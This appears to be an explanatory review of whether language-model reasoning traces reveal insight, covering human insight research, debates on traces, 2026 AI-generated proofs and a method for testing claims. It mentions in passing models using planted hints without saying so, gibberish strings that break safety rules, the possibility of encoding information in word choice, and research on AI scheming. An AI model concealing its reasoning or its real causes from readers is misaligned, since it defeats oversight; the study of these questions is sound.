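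Scores also differed between models. Participants got 37.8% of the questions about R1 right but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. With only about 25 questions per model, the difference may come from the particular questions rather than from anything general about the two models.

### Noticing what is missing

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one model's moral judgment of a scenario with a picture, along with its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had planted a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission in reasoning that was originally sound. Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the sound texts.

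Omissions matter most for claims of insight. Claude's answer to the Putnam problem, for example, left out the very argument that would have shown some insight. Park and colleagues found that confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40%. (Language models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other errors, so using an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem.)

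Participants who agreed with the system's verdict tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues read this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. But participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have made them disagree.

### How a trace comes to look like insight

Palod and colleagues suspect that familiar problem-solving phrases lead people to infer that a model is reasoning and that its answer must therefore be right. This inference works fairly well with people. When a colleague says "wait" halfway through a calculation, they have usually noticed something, and most of us have decades of practice at reading such signs.

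Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the inference is unwarranted for models. They write that a person may say "aha" to mark a sudden change of mental state, but a model that has just written "aha" differs from before only in having one more token in its context. That is true of the model's input, but the claim is too strong if it means that nothing inside the model corresponds to the word. Jiang and colleagues found that a general signal of progress in Qwen3-8B's activations dropped just before phrases such as "Wait". The rule people use for each other may therefore partly hold for some models, but how far it holds needs to be measured.

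Readers don't agree on what the phrases indicate. *ReTrace* (2025) compared ways of displaying traces, using questions whose answers were easy to check. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation, but most of the others said they trusted the model more because they understood it better. Prior beliefs matter too. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people's ratings of logical reasoning in texts followed their opinions about whether machines can think. Skeptics can therefore under-read a trace for reasons that have little to do with its content.

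Selection strengthens the impression of insight. If a model wrote 100,000 traces without any insight, and one in 10,000 happened to read exactly like a breakthrough, a researcher looking for a memorable illustration would still have ten to choose from. A reader who saw only the chosen one couldn't know about the rest. DeepSeek's "aha moment" reached the public this way, as one excerpt chosen because it was striking.

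Knowing the outcome also affects how people read a trace. Readers who know that the final answer is right will look for a turning point in the reasoning, and a "Wait" is an obvious candidate. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, the decision to recheck looks like the turning point, but resampling showed that it wasn't. If the same trace had ended in a wrong answer, readers would probably have seen the recheck as dithering.

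### What people can report about their own thinking

The rule that readers carry over from people to traces is imperfect even for people. In their 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgments and solutions, so when asked, they name a cause that seems plausible. These reports are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but they go wrong when the real cause is easy to miss or seems unlikely.

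Their most relevant example is an experiment on insight that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After participants had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds.

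When asked how they had thought of the solution, participants gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even with persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the real hint, the moving cord. Maier also used a decoy, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had shown did not help. Participants who saw the decoy before the real hint all credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part.

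Nisbett and Wilson report a similar failure in a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter. Participants took a pill before receiving electric shocks of increasing strength. The pill did nothing, but the experimenters told some of them that it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks also produce. These participants tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 reported thinking anything like this. In one typical answer, a participant said he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks.

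Models do much the same when they use a planted hint without mentioning it, so an incomplete account doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. But Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is disputed. Critics have pointed to flaws in some of the experiments and argued that people do have access to some causes, so it is more useful to ask when they do. People in these two experiments also gave their reports afterward, when an experimenter asked. A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud during a task, which psychologists generally trust more than recollection, although they still check it against other evidence.

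An unnoticed hint can even add to the sense of insight. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, some participants received hints that they could not report afterward. Their odds of describing a correct solution as a sudden insight rather than the product of analysis were 1.87 times as high as without a hint. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is about 1.2 to 3), but its direction agrees with Maier's result. A person who says "it just came to me" may therefore have had outside help without noticing it.

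### How often human insights are right

People are also poor at telling that an insight is coming. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) compared algebra problems with classic insight problems, which usually mislead the solver at first. People's sense of whether they would be able to solve a problem, called the feeling of knowing, predicted their success on the algebra problems but not on the insight problems. While they worked, they also rated how close they felt to a solution. These "warmth" ratings rose more steadily in algebra, whereas on insight problems they tended to stay low and then jump just before the answer. So a person's running commentary on their progress is informative for routine work but much less so when the solution depends on seeing the problem differently.

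You also can't tell from a solution how someone reached it. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* asked people to work out magic tricks, including one where a ball vanishes and reappears under a cup. Some people may solve it by suddenly realizing that there are two identical balls, while others first notice that the magician never put the ball in his hand and work from there. Participants attributed 29% of 971 attempts to insight, and the share varied widely between tricks.

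Answers that people reach by insight are more likely to be right than answers they reach by analysis. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with timed puzzles. In a typical word puzzle, participants saw "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and had to find a word that goes with all three (apple). They had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. They pressed a button when they had an answer, gave it, and then said whether they had reached it by insight or analysis.

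*Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, a Drexel University news release by Otto, reports that 94% of insight answers to word puzzles were correct, compared with 78% of analytic ones. In visual puzzles, where people had to identify an object in a scrambled picture, 78% of insight answers were correct, compared with 42% of analytic ones. In both cases, the odds of being right were between four and five times as high for insight answers. Salvi told Otto that the common faith in insights could have been a fallacy, since people tend to report the ones that worked and forget the others. Counting every insight, as this study did, corrects for that selection, and the same method applies just as well to traces.

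Salvi and colleagues explain insight's advantage by proposing that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work is complete. A solver who runs out of time before then has no answer to give, while an analytic solver has partial results and can guess from them. Consistent with this, analytic thinking led to relatively more wrong answers and fewer missed deadlines. The deadline may therefore account for some of insight's advantage. People also classified their answers after giving them, and an answer that felt obviously right may have been more likely to be labelled "insight".

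The pattern has held up in other studies, but the absolute accuracy varies. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* tested more than 400 people on three sets of word puzzles. It reports accuracies of 63% for insight and 38% for analysis on one set, 63% and 34% on another, and 38% and 19% on the hardest, where most of the answers that people credited to insight were therefore wrong.

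In *How Difficult Was It?*, participants reported an "aha" with 56% of their correct answers and 16% of their incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. About two-thirds of their answers were correct. From these figures, an answer with an "aha" had an estimated 88% chance of being right, compared with 52% for an answer without one. An "aha" is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the person restructured the problem.

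### When the feeling attaches to the wrong thing

An "aha" feeling from one source can also make something else seem true. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to rate the truth of factual statements in which one word was an anagram. One example, given in Indiana Public Media's *How eureka moments can warp our judgement*, is "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence of how light the metal is. Yet people rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false, and the effect was stronger when they reported an "aha" (a moderate effect size of 0.63 standard deviations).

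The same researchers repeated the experiment with 3,000 people, extended it to statements that nobody can easily check, such as "people's core qualities are fixed", and got the same result (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*). In a further experiment with 1,005 people, described in the preprint *The ring of truth*, the feeling had this effect only when it coincided with the statement.

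A false insight can also be hard to give up. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, participants compared their solutions with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong solution as correct. Their "aha" ratings averaged 3.29 in those cases, compared with 2.44 when they admitted the mistake.

This may apply to people who read traces. Following a difficult derivation until it suddenly makes sense tends to produce an "aha", and the reader has it while looking at text that seems to describe the model's realization. Laukkonen and colleagues did not study readers of traces, so the connection is a guess, but it would fit DeepSeek's remark that the R1-Zero episode was an aha moment for its researchers too.

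### Why the human figures don't carry over

In people, a reported insight is informative but fallible. Researchers know roughly how informative it is because they recorded failures as well as successes. Their figures come from people solving short puzzles, and there is no reason to expect those figures to hold for a model that uses the same words.

In the smallest model d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied, the odds of a right answer on mathematics problems were about a third as high in traces with a change of strategy as in traces without one. A change of strategy isn't the same as a sudden feeling of having the answer. But a reader who took these changes as a sign of coming success, as one reasonably might with a person, would have been wrong more often than right.

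The link between word and state is also much less stable in models. People's use of "aha" presumably varies, but nobody can make a person say it a thousand times more often within days without changing how well they solve problems. Developers did roughly that with "wait" in Qwen2.5-32B by fine-tuning it on R1's output. A likelihood ratio for "wait" measured in the fine-tuned model would be useless for the version trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, which hardly ever writes the word.

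## Whether a trace can be evidence of understanding

Researchers could know exactly how often "Wait" leads to a right answer in a given model and still disagree about whether the model understood the problem. Expert opinion on such questions has changed quickly. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus recalls that researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, and that such models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pavlus defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A model can reach a sound conclusion even when its written steps don't follow, so the conclusion alone doesn't show that the trace is logical.

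### The argument against trusting traces

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating traces as thinking at all. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Models learn from human writing, so their traces sound like human scratch work whether or not the phrases serve the same purpose.
2. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing guarantees that the steps are correct.
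3. Where a program can check the steps, right answers often follow wrong steps.

They conclude that a plausible trace is no reason to trust an answer, and that anyone who needs to rely on the answer should verify it directly.

The first premise is well supported, since some models wrote "Wait" before any reinforcement learning. The second is mostly true but proves less than it seems to. A teacher who marks only final answers still rewards good working, because students who multiply correctly get more answers right. The same should hold for a model to the extent that its answers depend on its written steps, which varies by model and task.

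For the third premise, Kambhampati and colleagues rely on their maze experiments and on a study of question answering with Llama and Qwen models. In that study, they split questions into smaller problems that a program could check, then fine-tuned models on right answers paired with either correct or incorrect traces. The models trained on correct traces often wrote a wrong trace before a right answer, and they were less accurate than the models trained on incorrect traces. This is good evidence that training on incorrect traces can help a model. But it doesn't show that traces have no effect on the answers of models trained in the usual way. For example, planted errors often led Gemma to a wrong answer when the questions were hard.

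The position paper's conclusion is more modest than its title, a call for researchers to stop anthropomorphizing. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable, but think this could be "a fortuitous coincidence" that users can't rely on and that further training might remove. Their argument excludes commands that a model sends to outside tools, which those tools must be able to interpret, and research into how the tokens help the model.

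The second exclusion matters because such research can test whether a sentence's effect matches its meaning only by coincidence. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, the chance of a right answer jumped at the sentence where the model began converting the number to decimal, as a reader who understood the sentence would expect. One such match could be luck, but coincidence would become a poor explanation if researchers kept finding them.

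Kambhampati and colleagues also give a formula for the speculative idea that a trace works like an addition to the prompt:

P(correct | task + added text) > P(correct | task alone)

The inequality can hold even if the added text means nothing to a person. Unreadable strings, for example, can make a model break its safety rules. The inequality also holds if the task is to price 12 tickets at $4 each and the added text is "12 × 4 = 48", which helps because it is true and relevant. The inequality describes what a useful trace does, but doesn't distinguish a meaningful trace from a meaningless one.

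### Can "aha" mark a change inside the model?

Kambhampati and colleagues separately argue that the "aha" in DeepSeek's "aha moment" is not a sign of sudden insight. They say models "do not have any such internal state", since writing "aha" only adds one token to the context.

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so if someone typed "aha" into the trace, the model would continue from the same state as if it had written the word itself. But a person who says "aha" after solving a puzzle is in a different state from someone who says it because a friend asked them to.

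However, the argument compares the wrong moments. For "aha" to mark a change, the change has to come before the word and help produce it, so the useful comparison is between the forward pass that produced "aha" and passes some way earlier. In between, the model may have written a line of algebra, and its activations may now encode a conflict between that line and an earlier one. The drop in Qwen3-8B's progress signal just before "Wait" is an internal change, though not necessarily a realization.

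A one-token difference can also matter a lot, just as moving one chess piece can produce checkmate. How much a token matters depends on what the network computes from it.

Activations can give a person reading the trace information that the text doesn't, even though the text determines them. A defender of the argument could reply that they add nothing, since anyone with the weights could recompute them from the text. But a person can't do that just by reading, which is why a probe can detect an answer that the text has not yet revealed.

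The typed-in "aha" suggests a way to tell a meaningful word from an empty one. If a model gives "Wait" a probability of 90% after one line of working and about 1% after most others, something about that line must have made the difference. If the probability is 5% after every line, a "Wait" is the result of a random draw. The reader sees the same word in both cases. The high probability in the first case shows that the word was a response to something, but not that the model found an error, since unfamiliar text can also prompt expressions of doubt.

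The one-token argument therefore doesn't show that "aha" is meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues also ask for evidence "beyond circumstantial" that reasoning tokens correspond to internal computations. Steering experiments have begun to provide this evidence for a few open models, but none of these experiments shows that a particular "aha" in a trace was a response to an insight.

### Tasks that require writing

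Other researchers think traces leave out a lot but are still informative, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. METR, for example, compares a trace to a scratchpad. The main reason for this view is how standard language models are built.

Within a pass, information moves up through the network's layers. The pass for a later token can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only to compute something in a higher layer. A chain of steps in which each depends on the last, and which stays entirely in the activations, therefore can't be longer than the number of layers. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token goes back in at the bottom and the chain can continue. A model with 60 layers can't carry out 1,000 dependent steps without writing something along the way. (Some experimental models feed their activations back in directly, so the argument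 doesn't apply to them.)

This shows that on long enough tasks a model must do some of its work in the written tokens, but not that people can read that work. In principle, a model could record a number through its choice of synonyms. For a model trained on human language, writing the number down is the obvious method, and most traces probably do work this way. But rewarding only the final answer gives the model no particular reason to keep its notes readable. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that even researchers who want to monitor models through their traces call the opportunity to do so "fragile". They treat this as a concession, but calling the opportunity fragile also implies that it exists.

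The evidence broadly fits the view that traces are more informative on harder tasks. R1's final answer was often predictable from the start on recall questions, but on graduate-level science questions it developed as R1 wrote the trace. Which tasks are hard depends on the model.

A trace may also show an insight without showing where it came from. A model has to work through a long calculation in the text, but an insight might need only a few steps, which could all happen within a single forward pass.

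### Judging a change of course by its results

On a functional view, a model's changes of strategy count as insight if they reliably turn failure into success on new problems, whether the model writes "aha", "brain fart" or nothing. This view has the advantage of applying the same standard to models as to people, whose own reports of how they solved a problem are often wrong.

This criterion is too broad. Someone who abandons a failing method for another at random will sometimes succeed without seeing the problem in a new way. So will someone who always falls back on a slow but reliable method, as the model did when it found the number of binary digits in 66666.

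A supporter could answer that a well-chosen change should succeed more often than an arbitrary one made at the same point. This test would rule out luck, but the reliable fallback would still pass it. To exclude the fallback, the supporter must also require the new approach to exploit something particular about the problem, as treating *a* as the unknown does in DeepSeek's equation. Someone has to look at the solution to check this, because success rates can't establish it. The supporter could instead count the fallback as insight. That is reasonable for an engineer who only needs right answers, but it drops the idea of restructuring that made insight interesting to psychologists.

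The functional view also makes the trace less important, because a model could restructure a problem in its activations and write only the solution. In practice, someone who holds this view would agree with Kambhampati and colleagues that one should check the result rather than the trace.

### What the proofs of 2026 show without a trace

In 2026, models began solving mathematical problems that no person had solved, which made mathematics a much better place to judge them by their results. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers in the collection, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each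 step, accompany 42% of them. Only 21% are counterexamples.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard (in effect, too hard for any fast algorithm) to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working toward a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof relies on "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here turns a short message into a long, highly redundant string, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The model's code differed from both the "long code" and the "short code" that experts already knew.

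Moshkovitz could recognize this without being told how the model found the code, because she compared the construction with earlier ones. The model's prose can't have swayed her either, since she called the paper "horribly written", complained of irrelevant citations, and had to ask another AI model to piece together claims scattered through the text. These were first reactions, and Aaronson wrote on October 7 that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs. But the Lean proof establishes that the argument works, and an expert can often see that a construction is unfamiliar before following every step.

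The separate check of correctness matters because convincing proofs can be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to contain an error. An AI proved the conjecture in November 2026.

A result can also be important without being very original. The October release included the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented, but on its originality they quote the verdict "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The paper proves a new sieve (a tool for studying primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

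The model's proof on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is closer to the psychologists' idea of insight. The problem is to determine whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the version for whole-number solutions in 1970. As Leech and colleagues explain, the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a certain kind of formula that picks out the integers among the rationals. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. Avoiding the step where everyone else was stuck looks like restructuring the problem, and mathematicians can see it in the proof itself.

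### How much insight a proof requires

An earlier result shows how experts can disagree about the insight in a proof they all accept. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

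Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, and he got more unit distances by using more primes. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians behind the *Remarks*, describes how the new proof instead keeps the primes fixed and moves through number systems of higher and higher degree. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why people were unlikely to try this. For any single number system of the relevant kind, the natural calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help.

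By the classical definition, that reversal is a good candidate for an insight. But Timothy Gowers notes in the same document that one could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers doesn't claim that this is what happened. To make the question more precise, he describes a measure of difficulty that his research group has discussed:

difficulty = 2^k + t

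Here k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. Surprising hints should count for more. If experts had put the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 16 (an invented figure), the hint "look for a counterexample" would be worth four bits. Simply counting the two options, looking for a proof or for a counterexample, would give it only one bit.

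For the unit distance problem, Gowers's next hint is to generalize the best known construction. Sawin suggested another, to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full list of hints would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous human proof about a related problem, but he admits this is speculation.

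The measure can help separate insight from blind search if one also knows how much computing the model used. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the October results took 1 to 20 million tokens each on average. If trying one idea took 10,000 tokens (also an invented figure), 20 million tokens would cover 2,000 ideas, equivalent to about 11 bits of hints. A proof that needed 30 bits would take about a billion blind attempts. A model that found it within 20 million tokens must have had a good way of choosing what to try, which is much of what people mean by insight. Nobody has measured k for any of these proofs, so for now this only frames the question.

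Judging originality from the proof alone can also mislead. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the *Remarks*, observes that the model's paper left out references to closely related ideas in the literature. A reader who didn't know that literature might credit the model with ideas it had borrowed. A trace could help in such cases, because it might show where an idea came from.

### How mathematicians read the published traces

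Mathematicians used the trace this way for the unit distance proof. Alon and colleagues quote a passage about the possibility that an optimal arrangement might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples. The passage concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The trace also helped explain why the model had built its number systems in a slightly awkward way, since one line mentions "nuisances" that this choice would avoid. Victor Wang thought the trace probably showed that the model had drawn on particular papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

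Shankar read more into it. He noticed that most of the text was about finding a counterexample, and that the model went quickly through many ideas until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked out the proof methodically. He took this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to pursue long shots and a preference for constructions.

But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version. OpenAI calls the text it published "abridged". If the editing only removed text, the quoted lines are still the model's own. Even then, Shankar's observations are less secure, because cuts could change both the share of the text spent on counterexamples and how suddenly the model appears to settle on the crucial idea. The cuts might have removed many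 failed attempts, or earlier paragraphs that began just as optimistically and led nowhere.

The reasoning document that OpenAI released with a proof in quantum information theory also doesn't show where the key idea came from. The proof concerns how fast the chance of winning a game falls when players who share entangled particles must win many copies of it at once. Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the result in 2016, found the document "interesting but opaque" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). It states the problem, makes "a leap of intuition" about how to find the key mathematical object, and then calculates that the choice works. The document doesn't explain the leap, which is the part that might be an insight. Yuen wanted to know why the approach would have made sense to try, and he wrote that the formal proof in Lean gave him no understanding of that.

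There is even less to read for the October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning but doesn't identify which of the 372 problems they concern. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". More access is possible, since OpenAI previously shared 29 raw traces from an older model, o3-mini-high, which Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians analyze.

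### Three meanings of "understanding"

People who disagree about whether a model understood a problem may mean different things by "understood". One meaning is reliable performance when the problem varies. Evidence for this comes from testing the model on many altered and new problems. A single proof, however deep, doesn't show such reliability, but solving hundreds of open problems across most areas of mathematics is strong evidence of broad ability. Leech and colleagues also note that four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result, so the model seems able to build on what it has proved. A good trace for one problem adds little evidence of reliability, because the model might still fail on a variant.

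Understanding can also mean that a network represents a problem's parts and how they relate, and uses this internal model to find the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-route method for adding 36 and 59 is a small example, though Claude described a different method when asked. A model can therefore represent a problem usefully and still explain its work wrongly, and a correct explanation copied from a textbook would not show that it has such a representation. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine and alter its activations. A probe that predicts the coming answer is only weak evidence, because a network can encode an answer without having a model of the problem. Outside researchers can't run such tests on the model that produced the mathematical results while it remains internal to OpenAI.

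Others use "understanding" to mean the conscious experience a person has when a problem suddenly makes sense. Traces are especially poor evidence of this, because models learn from the writing of people who had the experience and can produce the same words with or without it. Strong performance doesn't settle the matter either, and measurements of activations would help only if researchers agreed on which kinds of computation, if any, are conscious. But a proof doesn't depend on what its author felt, so Moshkovitz could judge the new code in the Unique Games proof without knowing whether the model felt anything when it found the code.

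## How to test a claim of insight

Most claims that a model had an insight begin with one striking trace. An evaluator can test such a claim in ten steps, each ruling out a different way for a trace to look insightful when it isn't. As before, a "shift" is a change of strategy partway through a trace.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | A claim that fits any result |
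| 2. Define a shift before reading traces | A definition stretched to fit a good example |
| 3. Sample traces at random, failures included | One memorable trace picked from thousands |
| 4. Count how often the phrase appears without a correction | A habit of style |
| 5. Compare attempts at the same problem with and without a shift | Differences in difficulty between problems |
| 6. Record the answer before and after the shift | Reconsideration that leaves the answer as it was |
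| 7. Force an answer just before the shift | An answer the model could already give |
| 8. Alter or remove the shift and resample | A shift that made no difference to the outcome |
| 9. Try varied problems | A memorized solution, or a trick applied blindly |
| 10. Verify the final answer independently | A wrong answer that the grader accepts |

Few evaluators will have the time or access for all ten steps. A claim can still be worth making after four or five, as long as it goes no further than those steps support.

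### Before reading any traces

Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s shows what can happen without the first three steps. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares it with current research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Several teams taught apes to sign and wrote down the most impressive results. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without knowing it. One "sentence" of 16 signs only repeated a request for an orange.

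Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend stating a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the data would have to rule out. For "Wait", the null hypothesis is that the model writes the word equally often whether or not anything has gone wrong. The claim also has to be specific enough to be shown false, such as "R1-Zero solves equations like this one more often when it switches to treating *a* as the unknown" rather than "R1-Zero had an insight about the equation". An evaluator can then decide in advance how large a difference would count.

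It is hard to define a shift in reasoning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave different instructions to GPT-4o and to the people who checked its labels. GPT-4o could count a corrected hypothesis or a resolved contradiction as a shift. The human annotators had to ignore small fixes and look for a new method, as when a model solving x² − 5x − 14 = 0 switches from completing the square to factoring. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three LLM judges had to put each sentence in exactly one category, and they disagreed mostly about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed the strategy. Using separate labels for corrections and changes of strategy, and allowing both on the same sentence, would avoid that forced choice.

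The test also needs a definition of "error". In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics questions. They counted any false statement as an error, but not a sound attempt that the model later dropped. By that rule, a model that abandons a valid but unproductive method has changed strategy without finding an error.

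Random sampling requires a lot of reading when shifts are rare. At a rate of 1.5%, a thousand traces will contain about 15 shifts. An evaluator can estimate the rate from one random sample, then draw a second sample from the traces that a keyword filter has flagged. Some unflagged traces need reading as well. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had people read 100 mathematics traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained none of their cue phrases, and they found no shifts. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among such traces. That is higher than the 2.6% they reported for this model, so the filter could have missed as many shifts as it caught.

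The evaluator should also read the prompt. An instruction to write "Wait" whenever a check fails, like the one in that study's crossword prompt, cues the model roughly as Nim's trainers cued Nim.

### Counting phrases and comparing attempts

A test of whether a phrase signals insight needs to count both the times it accompanies a real correction and the times it doesn't. Both counts have to come from the model under test, because models differ so much. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge labeled how models checked their own moral judgments. Among traces that contained any check, 1.2% of QwQ-32B's had a self-correction, compared with 21.2% of Claude's. Another 94.8% of QwQ-32B's had only a shallow reconsideration.

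Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for models' tendency to change course when an attempt is already going badly. The later steps are needed to control for that.

Kang and colleagues' method for finding and checking the answers before and after a shift is worth copying. They used a language model only to recognize where a trace stated a candidate answer, which doesn't require solving the problem or judging the reasoning. A program then checked each candidate. When they tried two different models and two prompts for the first step, the first candidate turned up at similar places in the traces. The method misses shifts that come before the first candidate, but forced answering covers those.

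### A worked example

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's figures for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 show how to calculate a likelihood ratio from published results, and how little it can settle. They found shifts in 1.5% of 160,000 traces. Accuracy was 28.2% in traces with a shift and 66.1% in the others. Scaled to 100,000 traces, that gives:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shift | 423 | 1,077 | 1,500 |
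| Without a shift | 65,109 | 33,391 | 98,500 |
| All | 65,532 | 34,468 | 100,000 |

A shift appears in 423 of the 65,532 right traces, or 0.65%, and in 1,077 of the 34,468 wrong ones, or 3.1%. The likelihood ratio for a right answer is therefore

0.65% / 3.1% ≈ 0.21

Before anyone reads a trace, its answer has a 65.5% chance of being right, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Finding a shift multiplies those odds by 0.21, which gives 0.39 to 1, or a 28% chance. Finding no shift raises the chance only to 66.1%, because nearly all traces lack one.

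The ratio is useful to someone who has one trace, knows nothing about the problem's difficulty and wants to guess whether the answer is right. It is much less useful for judging what shifts do, because it isn't adjusted for difficulty. With the problem held fixed, the gap shrinks from 38 points to about 8. If a shift lowered the chance of success on some problem by that average amount, from 66% to 58%, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.4. The drop will be larger on some problems than on others, so no single adjusted ratio can replace 0.21.

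The ratio also measures how shifts relate to correctness, not to insight. Suppose, as an invented case, that 200 of the 100,000 traces contain a real insight, and that all 200 also contain a shift and end in a right answer. Shifts would appear in every trace with an insight and in 1,300 of the 99,800 others, or 1.3%. The likelihood ratio for insight would be about 77, while the ratio for correctness would still be 0.21. A trace with a shift would have a 13% chance of containing an insight, compared with 0.2% for a random trace. The published figures neither support nor exclude this case. To find out, someone would have to identify the traces that contain an insight by a standard that doesn't depend on the shift.

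### Interfering with the trace

The evaluator should use the same closing phrase every time to force an answer just before the shift, as Zhao and colleagues do with "The final result is". It is better to collect several samples, or the probability of each answer if the software provides it, than to rely on a single reply. If the model already gives its eventual answer at this point, the shift didn't produce that answer. If it doesn't, the shift may have mattered, and forcing answers at several later points shows when the eventual answer first appears.

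Resampling from just before and just after the shift is the most informative of the ten steps, because it compares continuations of the same half-written trace. However, it needs many samples. With 100 continuations from each point and success rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. With 400 from each point, that threshold drops to about 7.

Resampling also measures how much more often the model writes "Wait" at that point than elsewhere in the trace, which shows whether the preceding text prompted the word. It doesn't require access to the activations.

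An evaluator who alters the text should let the model continue from the altered step, because asking for the answer in a new turn lets the model work it out again from the question, as Jia and Mu note. The evaluator should also compare steps at similar depths. In Jia and Mu's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, the model followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through a trace but only 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through. Alternatives generated by the model itself are better than handwritten sentences, which had much less effect in the blackmail experiments.

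### Varied problems and checked answers

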